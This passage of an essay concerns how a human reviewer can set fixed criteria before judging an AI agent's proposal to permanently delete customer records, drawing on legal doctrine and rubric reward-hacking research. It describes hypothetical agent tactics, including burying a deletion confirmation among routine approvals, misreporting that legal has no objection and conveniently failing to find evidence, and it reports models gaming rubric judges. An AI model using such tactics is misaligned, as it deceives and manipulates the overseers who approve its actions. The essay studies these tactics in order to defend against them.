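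Some of the earlier methods already depend on fixing criteria in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener has to group the facts before the speaker picks any, and a reviewer who draws random checks has to choose the threshold 1/δ before the first draw.

### What the colleague writes down

The colleague doesn't need to know what the agent will propose, because the company already knows which kinds of action require approval. For any permanent deletion of customer records, the colleague might write:

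| Question | Answer written in advance | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| What would justify deletion? | The manager has stated in her own words that she wants the records permanently destroyed, and which ones | The colleague, from her messages |
| What would defeat it? | An instruction or legal duty to keep any of the records | The legal department |
| What else would defeat it? | A customer on the list who is still paying | The billing team, from its payment records |
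| What happens if the evidence runs out? | The agent archives the accounts and deletes nothing | Nobody, since the default applies automatically |

The last column matters because an agent will often settle a point itself when nobody else has been assigned to it. If it reports that "legal has no objection", it has answered the legal department's question itself. The colleague should also save a dated copy of the page where the agent can't edit it.

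Choosing the criterion early matters because many wrong readings look right by some standard. Suppose there are five reasonable criteria, and a right reading passes each with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.3, independently. If the colleague picks one criterion beforehand, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. If the agent instead sees all five results and then argues for whichever criterion its reading passes, a wrong reading passes at least one with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. A right reading almost always does, so the ratio drops to about 1.2.

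### When only explicit words will do

American courts apply *clear-statement rules* to some questions. Under such a rule, a judge won't read a statute as having a certain effect unless the statute says so explicitly, however good the argument that Congress implied it. In *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), state judges in Missouri argued that a federal ban on age discrimination overrode the state's rule that they retire at 70. The Supreme Court held that Congress must make its intention plain before a federal statute interferes with a state's choice of its most important officials. The judges lost because the ban didn't clearly cover them.

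Under the *Skidmore* factors, good reasons add weight to an agency's view. Under a clear-statement rule, they can't make up for missing words.

Permanent deletion is also a good case for a rule fixed in advance, which would require the manager to have written "permanently delete". A mistaken deletion can't be undone, a manager who wants one can easily write those words, and the colleague can look for them without following any argument. "Clear out" doesn't meet the rule, since the manager has also used it for archiving, and the agent's page about dictionaries, data policies and auditors doesn't change that.

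The rule will also block some deletions that the principal wanted. Suppose principals who want permanent deletion ask for it explicitly 60% of the time, and 2% of wrong deletion readings also rest on words that look explicit. Out of 1,000 deletion readings, 700 of them right, the rule would approve 420 right ones and 6 wrong ones. A colleague who judged by whether the less skilled agent was convincing would approve 665 right ones and 150 wrong ones. So the rule makes 245 more principals wait or send a second message, and it prevents 144 wrong deletions. These rates are invented, but the rule is attractive whenever a second message takes little effort and deletion is permanent.

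An agent can also try to get the manager to approve explicit wording, for example by drafting a confirmation that reads "Permanently delete unused accounts, as discussed" and sending it to her in a batch of ten routine approvals. The colleague should count only what the manager wrote before the agent raised the subject, or her reply to a neutral question from somebody else.

### The default when evidence runs out

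If the colleague hasn't chosen a default, the agent can help choose it on Friday afternoon by arguing that the audit leaves no time for more questions. The colleague can work out a default earlier by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let W be the cost of a wrong deletion, D the cost of delaying a right one, and p the probability that the reading is right. Approving costs (1 − p)W on average, and refusing costs pD. Approval is therefore better only if

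p > W ÷ (W + D)

The company's 80% requirement makes sense if a wrong deletion is four times as bad as a needless delay. That ratio seems low for records the company may be unable to replace. If a wrong deletion is 50 times as bad, the threshold rises to 98%. Archiving the accounts by Friday makes delay even less harmful. In the invented example, 98.6% of the deletions that the clear-statement rule approved were right, so the rule would meet even the 98% threshold.

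As a general rule, the default should be whichever option is easier to reverse, which isn't always inaction. If the manager asks the agent to stop a fraudulent payment that will clear at noon, nobody can undo the decision to wait.

A default also gives an advantage to anyone who prefers it. An agent that wanted to archive the accounts for its own reasons could do so by failing to find the manager's explicit request. The colleague should therefore record where people looked before concluding that there was no more evidence to find.

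### Evidence that early commitment changes judgements

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen had people evaluate male and female candidates for jobs such as police chief. Some candidates were streetwise and others had more formal education. Participants tended to decide that the job required whatever strengths the candidate of the preferred gender had, rather than rating the men and women as having different strengths. When participants committed to the hiring criteria before learning the candidates' gender, the discrimination disappeared.

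The colleague could make a similar mistake by deciding, after reading a good defence of deletion, that the data policy's definition of "inactive" is what matters. But in the hiring experiments the bias came from the participants' own preferences, not from anyone's argument. The study is also old. *Creative destruction in science*, which discusses attempts to re-examine several findings, including some on gender discrimination in hiring, warns that many published results don't readily replicate. The study is therefore better evidence that the mechanism is plausible than that the effect is any particular size.

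A larger body of evidence comes from scientific publishing. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews a study's hypotheses and methods and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

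Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports suffer less from selective publication of positive results and from analyses that produce too many false positives. Researchers were not randomly assigned to a format, so some of the difference between the formats may have another cause, such as researchers choosing registered reports for hypotheses they are less sure of. The comparison also doesn't show which of the positive results were true.

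The size of that gap therefore doesn't transfer to the review of an AI's readings, but the journal's commitment does. In a registered report, the journal makes a commitment just as the authors do, because it agrees to publish whatever the results are. The colleague should similarly commit to a decision for each possible outcome, including the awkward one where the agent's argument is excellent but the manager's explicit words are missing. Criteria without that commitment leave room to reinterpret a failure as a near miss.

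### Fixed methods of interpretation for models

A company can also fix the method that models use to interpret rules. To test this, He and colleagues wrote 12 instructions modelled on the *canons* that judges use to read statutes. One told the model to read a rule narrowly, and another to read it broadly. Five open models judged whether conversations complied with rules adapted from the published principles for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Without a canon, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios for 20 of the 56 rules.

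The measure of disagreement was *entropy*,

−Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

where P(y) is the share of interpreters that give verdict y. With yes-or-no verdicts, it is 0 when all agree and 1 when they split evenly. On the five rules with the most disagreement, entropy was highest or nearly highest when the models had no canon to follow. Some rules benefited from many different canons. Others benefited from only a few, including one that required a response to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Because the researchers picked the most contested rules, canons may help less with clearer ones.

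Their second remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model acted as 12 interpreters, each applying a different canon, while another revised the rule until the interpreters agreed more. "Minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033. The first figure is about what would result if one of the 12 interpreters dissented in every scenario, and the second if one dissented in about one scenario out of 12.

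Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wording saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet prioritising actions that reduce a risk is arguably a weaker duty than minimising the risk. He et al. acknowledge that some rewrites changed a rule's meaning, and that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that models follow the rulemaker's intent.

Entropy depends only on the models' verdicts, so if the company rewrote the manager's instruction as "Permanently delete every account without a login for twelve months", entropy would probably fall almost to zero whatever she had meant. The company should therefore show her any rewrite before an agent acts on it.

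A fixed canon is still useful because it keeps the agent from switching methods partway through its argument. It also lets the company choose which way the agent is likely to err. All five models leaned towards broad readings by default, though this varied by rule. A broad reading of an instruction can give an agent more power than the principal intended. The company might therefore require narrow readings of anything that permits an irreversible action, and broad readings of anything that forbids one.

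### Required and weighted criteria

With several criteria, somebody has to decide how to combine them. Suppose the colleague gives equal weight to four criteria and sets a pass mark of 0.7:

1. "Clear out" can mean "delete".
2. The data policy treats the accounts as inactive.
3. Last year's clean-up worked by deletion.
4. The manager has authorised permanent deletion.

The agent's reading meets the first three criteria, so it scores 0.75 and passes, even though nobody has authorised the deletion. If the colleague instead makes authority a required criterion, the reading fails regardless of its other scores.

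Easy criteria can pad a weighted list just as they pad a list of sub-claims. Without the criterion about last year's clean-up, the reading would meet two criteria out of three, score 0.67 and fail. Giving authority extra weight helps only until someone adds enough easy criteria. If authority has a weight of 4 and the other three criteria have 2 each, a reading without authority can score at most 0.6. Two more easy criteria with a weight of 2 each raise the maximum to 0.71, and the reading passes again.

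The colleague shouldn't make every criterion a requirement, though. If each required criterion has an independent 5% chance of rejecting a correct reading, four of them together reject about 19% of correct readings. The colleague should require only the few conditions without which the action would be unacceptable, and use the rest as supporting evidence.

Developers face the same choice when they train models with *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria that a judge model uses to score answers, usually as a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines how this affects medical advice. Training a small model on such sums raised its score on a benchmark's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters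 and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

The researchers saw the incentive before training anything, by editing the untrained model's answers and measuring how the weighted score changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as the score moved when they paraphrased an answer. A model could therefore leave out that recommendation and still raise its score by mentioning one extra item.

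Next they kept the wording of every criterion but grouped the criteria, so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in that group. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, about a third of the way back to the untrained model's score. Limiting the length of answers gave only 27.1, and changing the weights gave 25.3. Their full method, which also adds a failure clause to each group, reached 36.8. A failure clause is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. The conditions in the colleague's table that would defeat a deletion work in much the same way.

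These results support the idea that easy criteria shouldn't make up for a missing important one, but they don't show that strict requirements are always best. A version with partial credit for each group scored 36.3, and one in which the judge gave the whole list a single score got 36.7. All of them stayed well below the untrained model. The effect also depended on the subject, since training on weighted sums improved the appropriateness of the model's writing. The main reason to require authority for the deletion is that nobody should destroy the records without it.

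### Criteria that reward mentioning things

Better judges don't solve the problem either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and science rubrics. Either a weak or a strong model served as the *verifier*, which decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a panel of three much stronger models checked the results. At intervals, the researchers counted how many of the verifier's newly credited criteria all three panel members rejected.

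With the weak verifier, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. Of 53,447 errors, 36.0% involved accepting part of a requirement as the whole, 34.6% treating something unstated as stated, and 29.4% matching the criterion too loosely.

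A clear-statement rule fails if the model applying it treats unstated content as stated. A model checking whether the manager "explicitly authorised permanent deletion" may accept "clear out" because she seems to have had deletion in mind. The colleague can guard against this by requiring the model to quote the words it relies on, then looking for them in the manager's message.

Even when the verifier applied the criteria well, the trained model could be worse than the original. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when judging without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, overall quality by 1.02 and conciseness by 2.91.

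Mahmoud and colleagues think the mix of criteria may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether statements are true or forbid something carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The imbalance is understandable, because people can list what a good answer should include but can hardly list every way it could go wrong. But the evidence is correlational, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a rival explanation, that the weighted sum causes much of the damage. Since regrouping the same criteria recovered only a third of the loss in medicine, both explanations may be partly right.

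A company's checklist for AI readings could easily have the same imbalance. The agent can satisfy "cites the data policy", "considers alternative readings" and "addresses the risk of data loss" by mentioning each in a sentence, and still propose the wrong deletion. The colleague can rewrite these criteria so that they test a fact or rule something out. For example, "addresses the risk of data loss" could become "no account on the list has had a payment in the past twelve months".

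### Hidden, dropped and attacked criteria

The researchers could see the quality of medical advice fall because they had kept the physicians' criteria out of training. A company can similarly hold back a few criteria and use them only to audit decisions. These criteria stay useful only while the agent and its developers get no feedback on them, because training on the audit results would turn them into ordinary training targets. The company should still tell the manager that deletion requires an explicit instruction, so that she knows to write one.

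A related method varies which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so a shortcut that satisfied one criterion didn't earn a reward every time. Late in training, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with half the criteria dropped scored 57.4% on science questions under a stronger judge, compared with 50.4% without dropout. On medical questions, it scored 30.1%, compared with 28.2%.

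Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The smallest model gained nothing in medicine when half the criteria were dropped. Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time, so the researchers also tried dropping similar criteria as a group.

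Rubric criteria should be dropped at random only during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues always evaluate with the complete rubric, and whoever approves real deletions should always apply the authority requirement.

The colleague can also look for flaws in the criteria before using them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with several models. One writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task, another confirms that the answer's flaw is serious, and a third revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses credit and the other valid criteria remain. Across nine sets of paired answers, the better answer scored higher 77.1% of the time under the resulting rubrics, compared with 70.1% under rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% under the best competing method.

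In the deletion example, an attacker might point out that the criterion "the manager's message mentions deleting accounts" would accept "Please don't delete any accounts until the auditors have gone." The colleague could then require that the manager *instructs* the agent to delete them. This kind of test finds only the flaws the attacker thinks of, so it's worth using a different model from the agent as the attacker.

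### Criteria need interpreting too

Written criteria still have to be interpreted. If the manager writes "get rid of them for good", someone must decide whether that is an explicit instruction to delete permanently. Shan and Shao (2026) stress in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that rubrics are themselves written in natural language, and that their wording and format can change the scores a judge gives. Taken to its limit, this objection means the agent can argue about the criterion just as it argued about the instruction.

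A fixed criterion still helps, because whether a message contains an instruction to destroy records permanently is a much narrower question than what the manager wanted, and the answer is clear for most messages. The colleague can also test a criterion beforehand by having two people apply it separately to 20 old instructions. If they disagree on six of them, the criterion is too vague. American courts can similarly strike down a law that is too vague to guide behaviour. For borderline wording such as "for good", the colleague can decide in advance to treat the criterion as unmet whenever there is doubt.

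Unforeseen cases are harder. Suppose a customer on the list has a legal right to have her data erased by Thursday. The manager hasn't written anything explicit, so the rule would block a deletion the law requires. Courts have an exception for such cases too. As He and colleagues explain, the absurdity doctrine lets courts disregard or modify a provision when applying it would lead to a result no reasonable person could endorse.

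But a skilled arguer will claim that every inconvenient rule is absurd in the case at hand. The company can send the case to someone with the authority to supply the missing words, so that it doesn't have to judge the claim by the agent's argument. The data protection officer can read the customer's request and write "permanently delete this account". The criterion then needs no exception, and the other 1,999 accounts stay in place.

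### Changing the criteria

People also often don't know their criteria until they see some results. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They found that people need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but that grading helps them work out what their criteria are. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, which is a problem for a method that requires criteria in advance.

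Later work on training hasn't removed the difficulty. Some methods update the rubric as the model changes, but Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and the model adapt to each other, the criteria can drift and the system can end up in a feedback loop. Keeping the rubric fixed avoids that drift but gives the model time to find the rubric's weak points.

The colleague can do some of this learning by grading a dozen old readings before writing the criteria. They might find, for instance, that staff needed some of the deleted records two months after last year's clean-up. Old cases won't cover everything, so the colleague will still sometimes discover a missing criterion while reading the agent's defence.

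One reply is that any change to the criteria should apply only to future cases. This keeps the main benefit of precommitment, because the agent can't win the current case by persuading the colleague that the test is bad. It also lets the criteria improve.

Applying this reply strictly, though, can force a bad decision. Suppose the manager has explicitly asked for permanent deletion and nothing in the table rules it out, but the colleague notices that 40 customers on the list have open refund claims. If nobody had thought to include refunds in the criteria, waiting until the next case to add them would mean destroying records the company is about to need. A one-sided rule is safer for irreversible actions. A new criterion can stop the current action and trigger the default immediately, but a change that would make approval easier has to wait, so the agent gains nothing immediate by arguing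 for a looser test. The drawback is that some correct readings will be delayed while somebody examines a new problem that turns out not to matter.

Applying changes to the criteria only to later cases also gives less protection when the same agent keeps coming back. If the agent argues in every case that the authority requirement is too strict, its arguments never affect the current case, but over a year they may lead the colleague to loosen the requirement several times. The colleague can record what led to each proposed change and ask someone who hasn't read the agent's defences to approve it. That person can first apply the new criteria to old instructions that the manager later clarified, and count how many wrong deletions they would have allowed.
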